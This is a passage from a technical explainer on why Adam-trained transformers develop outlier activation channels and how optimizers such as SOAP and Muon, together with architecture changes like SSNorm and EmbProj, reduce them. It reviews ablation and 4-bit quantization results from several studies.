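Muon's even updates slow the growth of such a component but do not prevent it. They limit the size of each step, but many steps in the same direction can still add up, so keeping the weights small requires weight decay or an explicit bound on their norms.

Rotating the axes also leaves the length of a token's vector unchanged, so the symmetry doesn't limit that length. A model trained with Muon could still give the first token a vector hundreds of times longer than the others, spread over all its channels. If the whole tensor shared one scale, that token would set the step size for every token, and the others would be rounded more coarsely. Giving each token its own scale would avoid this.

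## SOAP and Shampoo on models of about 130 million parameters

The symmetry argument predicts that models trained with SOAP or Shampoo will develop fewer outlier channels than models trained with Adam. He and colleagues were the first to report this result, in the conference version of their 2024 study, where they call it "a previously unknown benefit" of such optimizers. An earlier draft, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024), compared Adam only with gradient descent, on a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Gradient descent trained that network as fast as Adam did. With normalization layers in place, the network's RMS kurtosis fell during training with gradient descent, while with Adam it peaked at around 40 in some layers. Gradient descent lacks both Adam's dependence on the axes and its separate step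 sizes, so the comparison could not show which of them mattered.

### Adam's rule on rotated axes

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) describe SOAP as equivalent to running Adam in a rotated space, so it keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes and changes only the axes they apply to. SOAP should therefore produce outliers if adaptive step sizes cause them by themselves, but largely avoid them if the cause is applying those step sizes to individual channels.

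He et al. ran this comparison on a transformer with six blocks, a width of 768 and about 130 million parameters. They trained it on CodeParrot, a collection of Python code. It used the common Pre-Norm design, which places a normalization layer before each attention and feed-forward layer.

They also ran a second pair, built on AdaFactor, a version of Adam that saves memory. Instead of an average for every squared gradient, AdaFactor stores one number $r_i$ per row and one number $c_j$ per column, the running averages of the summed squares in each, and estimates the missing entries as

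$$v_{ij} \approx \frac{r_i\, c_j}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix then needs 2,000 stored numbers instead of a million, but each weight still has its own step size along the original axes. The rotated partner in this pair is AdaFactor in Shampoo's eigenbasis, which is nearly Shampoo itself. To see why, take the version of Shampoo with the power $-1/2$ and write its update in the axes given by the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$. With $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ for the two sets of eigenvalues, each entry of the rotated gradient $G'$ becomes

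$$\frac{G'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\lambda_i\, \mu_j}}.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the average sum of squares in row $i$ of $G'$, which is AdaFactor's $r_i$, and $\mu_j$ likewise equals $c_j$. The two updates therefore differ only by a constant shared by the whole matrix. Practical versions differ a little more, since the eigenvectors change during training and the software recomputes them only at intervals.

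In both pairs, the rotated optimizer produced much lower kurtosis than the unrotated one and trained at least as fast per step. The batches were large (4,096 sequences) because SOAP and Shampoo save the most steps at large batch sizes. The schedule also held the learning rate at its peak of 0.001 for most of the run, which He and colleagues note makes outliers worse under Adam and AdaFactor. Neither choice seems to explain the difference in kurtosis, since the rotated optimizer still had the lower kurtosis each time they repeated the two comparisons at several batch sizes with a learning rate that fell gradually.

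This experiment tested the symmetry more cleanly than most practical training runs would, because it lacked both of the features that break the symmetry directly in the residual stream. The normalization layers had no learned gains, and in the AdaFactor pair, the rotated optimizer also trained the embedding matrix, leaving only its vocabulary dimension of 50,000 tokens unrotated. Developers who keep the gains and train the embeddings with Adam may see a smaller benefit.

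The AdamW and SOAP runs may have differed in their averaging constants as well as their axes. SOAP used its defaults, 0.95 for both the gradient and its square, while the study's standard AdamW settings were 0.9 and 0.999. But the constants are unlikely to explain the difference in kurtosis. In another set of runs, He and colleagues turned off momentum and used 0.95 for the squared gradients under both optimizers, and kurtosis still grew less with SOAP.

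Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) separately reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and measured ordinary kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (roughly Adam without momentum), and about 3 with gradient descent. The largest weights in the Adam-trained models belonged to the outlier channels, so Adam must have given those weights larger updates than the rest.

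Their remedy, OrthoAdam, multiplies the gradients by orthogonal matrices before computing Adam's averages. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax so that a head can attend to nothing. Together these changes cut kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. Softmax-1 alone nearly eliminated the attention sink, lowering the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% in one comparison, but the outlier channels remained, so most of the drop in kurtosis must come from OrthoAdam. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 13.3 to 13.6. However, they kept the activations in high precision, so the test did not cover the rounding of activations, where outlier channels do the most damage.

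Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. Elhage and colleagues saw no such harm when they put random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks, and Kaul and colleagues report none with OrthoAdam. The results may differ because a rotation of the residual stream mixes only its channels, while a rotation of the parameter space can mix any weight with any other. SOAP avoids this problem by deriving its axes from the gradients. It usually trains faster than Adam, so avoiding the channel axes does not seem to raise its loss.

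### Where the large component goes

Lower kurtosis does not necessarily mean that the large component has disappeared. He and colleagues derive an identity that shows what else can happen. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations for $n$ tokens and $d$ channels, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d \cdot \text{RMS kurtosis} \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 \;=\; \sum_{\alpha,\beta} (X X^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

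The right-hand side grows as the token vectors become more alike. The left-hand side has one term for kurtosis and another for how strongly different channels rise and fall together. Rotating the channels doesn't change the lengths of the token vectors or the angles between them, so the right-hand side stays the same. A rotation can therefore only move some of the total from one term on the left to the other.

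In the extreme case, every token in a layer has the same vector, and the right-hand side is $n^2 d^2$. If that vector lies along a single channel, RMS kurtosis is $d$, the worst possible value, and the term for correlations between channels is zero. If it is spread evenly over all channels, RMS kurtosis is 1, the best possible value, and correlations between channels account for the rest of the $n^2 d^2$. The tokens are equally hard to tell apart in both cases.

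Under AdamW, kurtosis followed the similarity between tokens. In a Pre-Norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the worst outliers reached a kurtosis above 1,000, and its average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8. In the 130-million-parameter model, SOAP and the rotated AdaFactor produced token vectors that were more alike than those from AdamW and AdaFactor, but their kurtosis was lower because correlations between channels made up almost all of the total.

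The tokens still shared a large common component, but these optimizers kept it from concentrating in a few channels, which is what the symmetry predicts. Only quantizing the model can show whether that component interferes with rounding.

### Learning rate and epsilon

Lowering Adam's learning rate can provide some of the same benefit. He et al. found that cutting the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers in several versions of the 130-million-parameter model without slowing training. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, a cut to 0.0006 had the same effect.

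Adam amplifies small gradients the most. A larger $\epsilon$, the constant that Adam adds to $\sqrt{v}$, weakens this effect, so weights with small gradients train more as they would under gradient descent. For example, if one weight has $\sqrt{v} = 0.01$ and another has $\sqrt{v} = 0.00001$, Adam with the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ amplifies the second weight's gradient about 1,000 times as much as the first's. With an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$, the ratio drops to 92.

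Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ steadily lowered the 130-million-parameter model's kurtosis, averaged over three random seeds. Values below $10^{-6}$ had similar effects, presumably because $\sqrt{v}$ was larger than $10^{-6}$ for most weights. Training did not slow noticeably as long as $\epsilon$ stayed below $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

To find out why these settings matter, He and colleagues split each change in kurtosis by powers of the learning rate. The numerator of RMS kurtosis is a fourth moment. For a single token and channel with value $x$, a training step that changes the value by $\delta$ changes its fourth power by

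$$(x+\delta)^4 - x^4 = 4x^3\delta + 6x^2\delta^2 + 4x\delta^3 + \delta^4.$$

Since $\delta$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate, the first term is linear in the learning rate, the second is quadratic, and so on. The linear term can have either sign, but the quadratic term is never negative. Suppose a channel has the value 10 and each step moves it by 0.1, up or down at random. The linear term is then +400 or −400 and averages to zero, while the quadratic term adds 6 every time. Random movement alone therefore increases the fourth moment, and increases it faster for larger channels. Halving the learning rate cuts the quadratic term to about a quarter.

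In runs without momentum, the quadratic term did drive the growth of the fourth moment in the standard Pre-Norm model. A smaller learning rate, a larger $\epsilon$ and SOAP each reduced it, which is one possible explanation for why all three changes help.

The account is less convincing for ordinary training. When He and colleagues restored momentum, the linear term dominated. This may be partly because momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps, and the split between terms depends on the number of steps. If a channel moves from 10 to 11 in one step, the quadratic term is 600. Over ten equal steps, the quadratic terms total only about 66, and almost all the rest of the change counts as linear. The analysis therefore cannot establish whether outliers in momentum-trained models come from accumulated random movement or from a steady push in one direction.

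### The Outlier Protected block

He and colleagues also designed a transformer block that suppresses outliers under AdamW. Their Outlier Protected (OP) block drops the normalization layers that normally precede attention and feed-forward layers. It computes

$$\hat{X} = X + \beta\,\mathrm{Attention}(X), \qquad X_{\text{out}} = \hat{X} + \beta\,\mathrm{FeedForward}(\alpha\hat{X}),$$

where $\beta$ is well below 1, so that each layer adds only a small amount to the residual stream, and $\alpha$ keeps the feed-forward inputs at a sensible size. Removing normalization can let attention scores grow until every token attends to just one other, which destabilizes training. The OP block prevents this with QK-Norm, which normalizes the query and key vectors before attention compares them.

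He et al. built up the OP block in stages on the 130-million-parameter model. With AdamW, peak kurtosis at the entrance to the second block averaged 132 for the standard design. Scaling down what each layer adds lowered it to 46, adding QK-Norm lowered it to 13, and removing the remaining normalization layers lowered it to 4.3. At 1.2 billion parameters, the OP and standard blocks both had a perplexity of 13.9.

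He and colleagues concluded that normalization shares the blame for outliers with Adam's per-weight scaling.

### Rounding OPT-125m to 8 bits

He and colleagues tested quantization on OPT-125m, a design with 125 million parameters, 12 blocks and a width of 768. They trained each version on books and Wikipedia, then rounded weights and activations to 8-bit integers (int8), except in the output layer. In the table, Pre-LN is the Pre-Norm design with standard layer normalization.

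| Block and optimizer | RMS kurtosis | Perplexity after int8 rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN, AdamW with large learning rate and $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 216.2 |
| Pre-LN, SOAP | 5.1 | 16.43 |
| OP, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.87 |

Rounding to int8 raised the perplexity of the Pre-LN model trained with SOAP by about 11%, from 14.80. The OP model's perplexity rose by only 1%, from 14.71. Rounding did less damage to the Pre-LN model trained with AdamW's default settings than to the one trained with the settings in the table, but it still raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4. SOAP therefore produced a better model before rounding and preserved most of its quality afterwards.

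The comparison in the first two rows does not isolate the rotation as well as the CodeParrot experiment did, because the SOAP run went back to an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. This difference should favour AdamW, because a larger $\epsilon$ generally reduced outliers elsewhere in the study.

The AdamW model's collapse is worse than its kurtosis of 43.6 would suggest. If a single channel out of 768 produced that whole score, it would be about 15 times the size of the others. An 8-bit step would then be about 0.12 times the size of the other channels, so rounding would change a value of that size by at most about 6%. He and colleagues measured kurtosis on the residual stream and averaged over tokens, but int8 rounding also affects values inside the blocks. The worst damage probably came from values that the measure missed or diluted, such as massive activations at a few tokens.

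SOAP did not help every architecture. He and colleagues also tried it with Gated Attention, a 2023 design by Bondarenko and colleagues that lets each attention head switch off its own output. With this design, SOAP's int8 perplexity was 16.7, slightly worse than the 16.0 that AdamW reached with a larger $\epsilon$. Gating reduces the need for the large values that support an attention sink, so there may have been few outliers left for SOAP to prevent. He and colleagues also used SOAP's default settings and expected tuning to improve its results, so the gap of 0.7 is weak evidence that SOAP is worse in this design. The result still suggests that SOAP's benefit depends on what else in the model limits outliers.

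A model that works well with 8-bit rounding may not work well with 4-bit rounding, where the steps are 18 times as large. Suppose again that one channel accounts for all of the SOAP model's kurtosis of 5.1. That channel would be about eight times the size of the others. If values in the other channels follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the 4-bit step would be about 1.1, and nine in ten of those values would round to only three levels. He et al. did not test 4-bit rounding, but Vlassis et al. later did for models trained with Shampoo.

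The study also does not show what SOAP does in larger models. The abstract of the conference version is easy to misread on this point, because it credits both the OP block and SOAP with reducing outliers "at scales of up to 7B parameters". The runs with 1.2 billion parameters (up to 90 billion tokens) and 7 billion parameters (6 billion tokens) all used AdamW and compared only the design of the block. The gated feed-forward layers common in current models were also left out, because they are themselves a source of outliers.

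## The Outlier-Safe Pre-Training recipe and its ablation at 1.4 billion parameters

Park and colleagues trained larger models, with 1.4 billion parameters, and rounded them to 4 bits instead of 8. Their recipe, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (OSP), combines Muon with two changes to the architecture. To see which parts of the recipe matter, they ran an ablation, a set of training runs that each leave out part of it.

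The Outlier-Safe Pre-Training recipe was meant to be usable in full-size training runs, which ruled out several earlier remedies. Shampoo and SOAP were too slow on the team's hardware and needed too much memory. Removing the normalization layers, as in the Outlier Protected block, or adding gates to attention would have produced models that existing inference software cannot run.

### One change for each source of outliers

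Muon replaces Adam for the matrices inside the blocks. Two things still break the symmetry directly in the residual stream: the learned gains in the normalization layers, and the embeddings, which Adam still trains.

Single-Scale RMSNorm (SSNorm) deals with the gains. Ordinary RMSNorm, the normalization in LLaMA models, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each channel $k$ by its own gain $g_k$. SSNorm has one learned number $\gamma$ for all channels:

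$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_k = g_k\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x_k}{\lVert x\rVert_2}, \qquad \text{SSNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

Park and colleagues tried two fixed scales, which would be simpler than a learned one, but both caused problems. When they divided the normalized vector by $\sqrt{d}$, activations were so small early in training that the loss fell slowly. A fixed scale of 1 made training unstable later. They concluded that the right scale changes during training. A single learned $\gamma$ can follow that change while treating all channels alike. They give no figures for these trials.

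"Outlier-Safe Pre-Training" also cites He and colleagues as evidence that normalization without learned gains prevents outliers, although that study found the opposite under AdamW. If SSNorm helps, it probably helps only when combined with Muon.

EmbProj deals with the embeddings, which Park and colleagues still trained with Adam, partly because these matrices are very large and orthogonalizing their updates lowered training throughput by a further 6%. Muon's inventors had also found that models converge better when Adam trains the embeddings. In *Survey of Optimizers*, Xu (2026) suggests this may be because training uses the rows of an embedding matrix very unevenly. A common word may occur thousands of times in a batch and a rare one only once. Setting all singular values of the update to 1 could then make the step in a noisy direction, based on a few rare tokens, as large as the step in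 a direction supported by thousands of examples.

EmbProj places a learned $d \times d$ matrix $P$ between the embedding and the residual stream, so a token with embedding $e_t$ enters the stream as

$$h_0 = e_t P.$$

A similar matrix comes just before the output matrix. Both start orthogonal, so at first they preserve the length of every vector. They also mix the coordinates, so a large value that Adam has built up in one coordinate of an embedding spreads over all the channels of the stream, as it would under a Hadamard rotation. EmbProj is learned and sits only at the two ends of the network, where Adam is still in use, whereas Elhage and colleagues placed fixed rotations around every block.

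### Why the network can still compute the same functions

Neither SSNorm nor EmbProj changes what the network can compute. A normalized vector always goes into a weight matrix $W$ next, so the gains can move into that matrix. With $x$ as a row vector,

$$\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\right) W \;=\; \gamma\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2}\,W', \qquad W' = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W.$$

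Each row of $W'$ is the matching row of $W$ multiplied by that channel's gain and a shared constant. When one normalization layer feeds several matrices, such as the query, key and value matrices, each absorbs the same factors. Every network with per-channel gains therefore has an SSNorm counterpart with identical outputs. Conversely, RMSNorm with every gain set to $\gamma/\sqrt{d}$ is SSNorm, so software written for ordinary LLaMA models can run a model with SSNorm.

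If $E$ is the embedding matrix, with one row per token, and $P$ is the EmbProj projection, then $EP$ has the same shape as $E$. After training, developers can therefore store $EP$ in place of $E$ and discard the projection. Conversely, a network without EmbProj is one with $P$ fixed to the identity. EmbProj therefore adds no capacity if the input and output embeddings are separate matrices. In a model that shares one matrix between them, the two projections would let the input and output embeddings differ, which adds some capacity.

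Folding of this kind is routine in model compression. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for deleting rows and columns from trained models, absorbs the normalization gains into the next weight matrix. *QuaRot* (2024) does the same before applying its rotations, because rotating before RMSNorm is equivalent to rotating after it only if no channel has its own scale. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard layer normalization needs an extra step, because subtracting the mean removes the component along the direction in which all channels are equal.

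Folding a gain changes which numbers the hardware rounds. If one channel has a gain of 50 and the others have 1, that channel's input to the next matrix multiplication may be about 50 times larger than the rest. After folding, the input is ordinary in size, and the corresponding row of weights is 50 times larger instead. Folding doesn't change the residual stream, because the gain acts only on the copy of the stream that a block reads. If SSNorm removes outliers from the stream itself, it must do so by changing the weights that training produces.

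The equation above also shows how this could happen. A small training step changes the folded matrix by

$$\Delta W' \;\propto\; \mathrm{diag}(g)\,\Delta W + \mathrm{diag}(\Delta g)\,W,$$

with $\gamma$ held fixed. In an exactly orthogonalized update, all the rows of $\Delta W$ have length 1, provided the matrix has at least as many outputs as inputs. Multiplying by $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ gives row $k$ a step of length $g_k$ instead. A channel with a gain of 3 then learns three times as fast as a channel with a gain of 1. The second term lets a change in one gain rescale everything that the next layer reads from that channel. Per-channel gains thus bring back separate step sizes for the channels, even when Muon trains the matrix.

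EmbProj works on the same principle. Adam sets the size of each entry of $\Delta E$ separately, but the stream changes by $\Delta E\,P$, and $P$ mixes the coordinates. Adam's entry-by-entry scaling therefore no longer follows the stream's axes.

With all three parts in place, the symmetry argument for Muon covers the whole residual stream. Suppose we replace $P$ by $PR$, for any rotation $R$, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match. The new network computes the same outputs with a rotated stream, since $R$ preserves the vector lengths that SSNorm uses. Muon preserves this relation at every training step. The embeddings receive the same gradients in both networks, so Adam updates them identically. At initialization, a randomly drawn orthogonal $P$ is as likely as $PR$. No direction in the stream is therefore special, and nothing makes outliers line up with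 the channels. The argument fails without SSNorm or EmbProj, because either the gains or the embeddings then act on individual channels.

### The 100-billion-token ablation

Park and colleagues trained six models with the LLaMA architecture on 100 billion tokens each. The data consisted of educational web pages, mathematics, synthetic textbooks and Python code. Each batch held 4 million tokens, so each model trained for about 25,000 steps. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on ten benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Random guessing would average about 25%, given the number of answer options in each benchmark.

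The table compares each model before quantization (16-16-16) and after round-to-nearest (RTN) quantization at 4-4-16.

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Average, 16-16-16 | Perplexity, 16-16-16 | Average, 4-4-16 | Perplexity, 4-4-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 26.5 | about 100,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 29.4 | 934.3 |
| Muon for every matrix, including embeddings | 361.35 | 41.0 | 11.7 | 26.3 | about 1,000,000 |
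| Muon and EmbProj | 703.23 | 40.0 | 12.3 | 31.0 | 99.7 |
| Muon and SSNorm | 66.69 | 41.8 | 11.2 | 36.6 | 43.3 |
| Muon, SSNorm and EmbProj (OSP) | 0.04 | 41.4 | 11.2 | 37.9 | 19.4 |

The kurtosis figures in the abstract, 0.04 and 1,818.56, both come from this ablation, not from the trillion-token run described just before them.

Before quantization, the Adam and OSP models performed about equally well. After 4-bit quantization, the Adam model scored little better than chance, while the OSP model kept about three-quarters of its margin over chance, though its perplexity still rose from 11.2 to 19.4.

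Only the full recipe held kurtosis near zero throughout training. Park and colleagues infer that an outlier forming anywhere in the network spreads to the rest of it. The symmetry argument explains more specifically why the partial recipes fell short, since each leaves either the gains or the embeddings acting on individual channels. It also predicts that using Muon on every matrix, with SSNorm but without EmbProj, should work, because neither the gains nor Adam would favour any channel of the stream. The ablation doesn't include this combination, which would have been a good test of the theory.

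SSNorm contributed more than EmbProj to 4-bit accuracy. Adding SSNorm raised the average by 7.2 points without EmbProj and 6.9 with it, while adding EmbProj raised it by 1.6 points without SSNorm and 1.3 with it. EmbProj on its own also worsened the unquantized model's perplexity from 11.4 to 12.3. This did not happen when SSNorm was present, and Park and colleagues do not explain why. The table gives one result per setup and no spread over random seeds, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

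Muon alone reduced kurtosis by only 13%, which seems to contradict the idea that Adam is the main cause of outliers, but its perplexity after 4-bit rounding was 934, about 100 times lower than Adam's. A perplexity of 934 is still useless in practice, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 934 tokens. Rounding increased the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by about 9 for Adam, 4.4 for Muon alone and 0.55 for OSP.

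When the weights were rounded to 4 bits but the activations only to 8, perplexity was already higher for Adam (21.6) than for Muon alone (13.8) or OSP (12.2). None of these models collapsed, so the collapse at 4-4-16 came from rounding the activations to 4 bits.

Rounding the key-value cache to 4 bits as well (the 4-4-4 setting) raised the OSP model's perplexity only slightly, from 19.4 to 19.6, but raised that of the model trained with Muon alone from 934 to about 10,000.

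### The hidden channels of the feed-forward layers

The symmetry argument does not apply to the hidden channels inside feed-forward layers. Park and colleagues tested how much these channels matter by applying a Hadamard rotation to them while the model ran, just before rounding. The rest of the model used RTN as before.

| Training setup | Average, 4-4-16 with rotation | Perplexity, 4-4-16 with rotation |
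|---|---|---|
| Adam | 27.2 | about 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 38.6 | 15.7 |
| Muon for every matrix, including embeddings | 33.3 | 24.5 |
| Muon and EmbProj | 36.3 | 22.1 |
| Muon and SSNorm | 38.6 | 33.7 |
| Muon, SSNorm and EmbProj (OSP) | 39.1 | 13.4 |

This one rotation cut the perplexity of the model trained with Muon alone from 934 to 15.7 and brought its average to within half a point of OSP's. Most of the damage to that model must therefore have come from the feed-forward hidden channels. The activations entering its blocks from the residual stream were still rounded to 4 bits without rotation, apparently with little harm.

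The same rotation hardly helped the Adam model, so much of its quantization damage must have come from other activations, most likely the ones that blocks read from the residual stream. The two models had the same architecture and nearly the same kurtosis, but only the Muon model worked at 4 bits with this simple fix. This is the best evidence in the ablation that Muon has an effect of its own.

The rotation also helped OSP, lowering its perplexity from 19.4 to 13.4. Even a model with almost no excess kurtosis had feed-forward activations that were hard to round. An online rotation adds computation each time the model runs, while SSNorm and EmbProj add none once folded.

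### Why kurtosis does not predict the damage

Under plain RTN, lower excess kurtosis goes with lower 4-bit perplexity for most of the models. The exception is the model that used Muon for every matrix, which had the third-lowest kurtosis but the highest perplexity, ten times Adam's. Kurtosis predicts perplexity less reliably with the feed-forward rotation. Muon alone had the second-highest kurtosis but the second-lowest perplexity, and Muon with SSNorm had the second-lowest kurtosis but the second-highest perplexity.

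One reason may be that a few extreme values can dominate the statistic. For example, if a layer has 2,000 channels and 1,000 tokens, and its ordinary values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a single value of 240 raises the excess kurtosis to about 1,570. If instead one channel has the value 200 at every token, the excess kurtosis is about 1,810. With a separate scale for each token, the single large value would make rounding much less accurate for only one of the 1,000 tokens, while the large channel would do so for all of them.

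These two results are close to the measured values for Muon alone and for Adam, but a single kurtosis figure per model is not enough to establish whether the real models differed in this way. The kurtosis of each token, or the share of tokens that contain an outlier, would help.

*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. It compared Adam and Muon for distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, followed by 4-bit quantization. On four benchmarks, the Muon-trained models had lower activation kurtosis and were more robust to rounding. On a fifth, the easy version of the ARC science questions, they were again more robust even though their kurtosis was slightly higher. The weight distributions were almost identical under the two optimizers, so they could not explain the difference.

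### How much of the effect belongs to Muon

The ablation shows what SSNorm and EmbProj add to Muon, but it includes no Adam model with either change or both. It therefore does not show how much Muon contributes when those changes are present. If Adam with both changes also had a kurtosis near zero, the choice of optimizer would hardly matter for preventing outliers.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that this is unlikely. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with Adam and a normalization layer that, much like SSNorm, had one global scale, and the outliers persisted. Elhage and colleagues got the same result with their single-scale layer, as did He and colleagues when they removed the gains entirely. EmbProj should not be enough under Adam either, because it separates the embeddings from the stream but Adam would still train every matrix inside the blocks along the stream's own channels.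 However, none of these experiments combined a single scale with EmbProj, and all used models several times smaller than those of Park and colleagues.

Park and colleagues also used very different peak learning rates, 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. The rates are not directly comparable, because the two optimizers produce updates of different sizes. But if Muon's updates were scaled in the usual way to match the size of Adam's, each Muon step would have moved the weights about a tenth as far. Since smaller learning rates tend to reduce outliers under AdamW, an Adam model trained at a lower rate might have degraded less under 4-bit rounding than the one in the table.

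Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, show that changing the architecture can reduce outliers considerably without replacing Adam. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and added a small learned gate after each normalization layer. In a model that already had gated attention, this lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. In a larger mixture-of-experts model, 4-bit floating-point quantization lowered the average benchmark score by 1.4 points with the gates and 1.8 points without them. The largest activations were still well above ordinary values, so the gates did not eliminate outliers as thoroughly as OSP appears to.

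Their study also casts doubt on Park and colleagues' reason for using SSNorm, which is the worry that per-channel gains amplify outliers. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that most gains stayed near 1, but the gain of the outlier channel fell as low as 0.004. The normalization layer therefore shrank the outlier almost to nothing before it reached the next matrix.

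Qiu and colleagues argue that the outlier serves to control the size of the other channels. In the earlier example of a vector with 999 channels of size 1 and one of size 100, the root-mean-square size is about 3.3, so normalization shrinks the ordinary channels to 0.3 and the large one to about 30. A gain of 0.004 then reduces the large one to 0.12, so the outlier has weakened the other channels by a factor of three while contributing little itself. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100 in an ordinary model, training diverged, which suggests that the model depended on the larger values.

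On this account, SSNorm might prevent outlier channels by removing an easy way to cancel them after normalization. This cannot be the whole explanation, because outliers persisted in the Adam models with a single scale. The account also leaves open how an OSP model controls the size of its activations without outliers. It might use a large component spread over many channels. Normalization depends only on the length of the whole vector, so such a component would weaken the rest of the signal just as effectively, and could do so without raising kurtosis.

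### Follow-up work in 2026

No one appears to have published an independent rerun of the ablation. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) repeats the conclusion that Muon alone is insufficient, but relies on the original results.

*Bit-by-Bit* (2026) applied Muon during quantization-aware training (QAT) at very low bit widths and found no clear benefit. Across several models and bit widths, Muon converged about as fast as AdamW, to a similar or slightly worse perplexity. In some layers, weights also oscillated more between neighbouring quantization levels. One possible cause is that rounding errors dominate the gradients at such low precision, which would leave Muon little useful structure to work with. However, the comparison used AdamW's learning-rate schedule for Muon, which may have put Muon at a disadvantage.

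## The Outlier-Safe model after one trillion tokens

The ablation models had each trained on only 100 billion tokens, and a recipe that prevents outliers for 25,000 steps might fail later. Park and colleagues therefore used the full OSP recipe to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, or about 250,000 steps. For comparison, they trained a standard Adam model of the same size on the same data. The learning rate rose over the first 5 billion tokens, stayed at its peak for most of the run and fell to zero over the last fifth. This schedule made the run a demanding test, because long training at the peak learning rate tends to worsen outliers under Adam.

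### Earlier large runs with Muon

In February 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues) presented Moonlight, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight has 16 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Park and colleagues claim that nobody had yet explored Muon on billion-parameter models and trillions of tokens, but this was already out of date when their preprint appeared in June 2025.

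Park and colleagues also make the narrower claim that theirs is the first production-scale model without outliers. Moonlight probably doesn't contradict this, because Liu and colleagues used AdamW for the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalization layers, and a similar setup had an excess kurtosis of 1,575 in the OSP ablation. Moonlight's checkpoints are public, so anyone could measure its outliers directly. "Production-scale" is a generous description of OSP's one-trillion-token run, though. Among the small open models that Park and colleagues use for comparison, Qwen 2 was trained on 7 trillion tokens and SmolLM 2 on 11 trillion.

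### Kurtosis and the feed-forward layers

Park and colleagues plot excess kurtosis over the whole run on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1,000. They report that it stayed low in the OSP model, with no late rise, but they don't give a final value for either model.

They also plot the activations that enter each weight matrix at four depths, for about 400 tokens. The top of each plot's axis gives a rough idea of the largest value:

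| Activations entering | Model | Block 1 | Block 7 | Block 15 | Block 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | Adam | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | OSP | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Attention output matrix | Adam | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| | OSP | 1.6 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Feed-forward layer | Adam | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| | OSP | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Feed-forward down-projection | Adam | 100 | 14 | 70 | 80 |
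| | OSP | 17.5 | 12 | 40 | 5,000 |

The query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward layer receive normalized vectors whose overall scale depends on the learned gains, so the smaller OSP values there mean little by themselves. The down-projection maps a feed-forward layer's hidden channels back to the residual stream. In block 22 of the OSP model, its input reaches about 5,000, more than 100 times the largest value anywhere else in that model's plots. This is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' statement that the model shows a "complete absence" of massive activations in every component they examined.

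The kurtosis curve cannot include these hidden channels. The plot for block 22 covers about two million values. If one of those values were 5,000 and the rest were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, the excess kurtosis would be about 25,000.

A large hidden value can also affect the residual stream. It multiplies one row of the down-projection matrix, and the layer adds the result to the stream. Unless that row is very small, the token's vector becomes much longer. The symmetry argument leaves open the possibility that the added length is spread over all the channels, which would not raise the kurtosis. Park and colleagues do not report the vectors' lengths, so we can't tell from their data whether this happens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes large down-projection inputs as a separate type of outlier, which in ordinary models arises in early layers and leads to massive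 activations in the stream. In the OSP model, the largest down-projection inputs appear in late layers.

### Benchmark scores at 4 bits

Park and colleagues then rounded both models to 4 bits with RTN and tested them on the ten benchmarks from the ablation. Chance is the score expected from random guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Adam, unquantized | Adam, 4-bit | OSP, unquantized | OSP, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
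| ARC | 25 | 59.5 | 25.7 | 57.5 | 45.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 40.6 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 64.0 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 44.9 |
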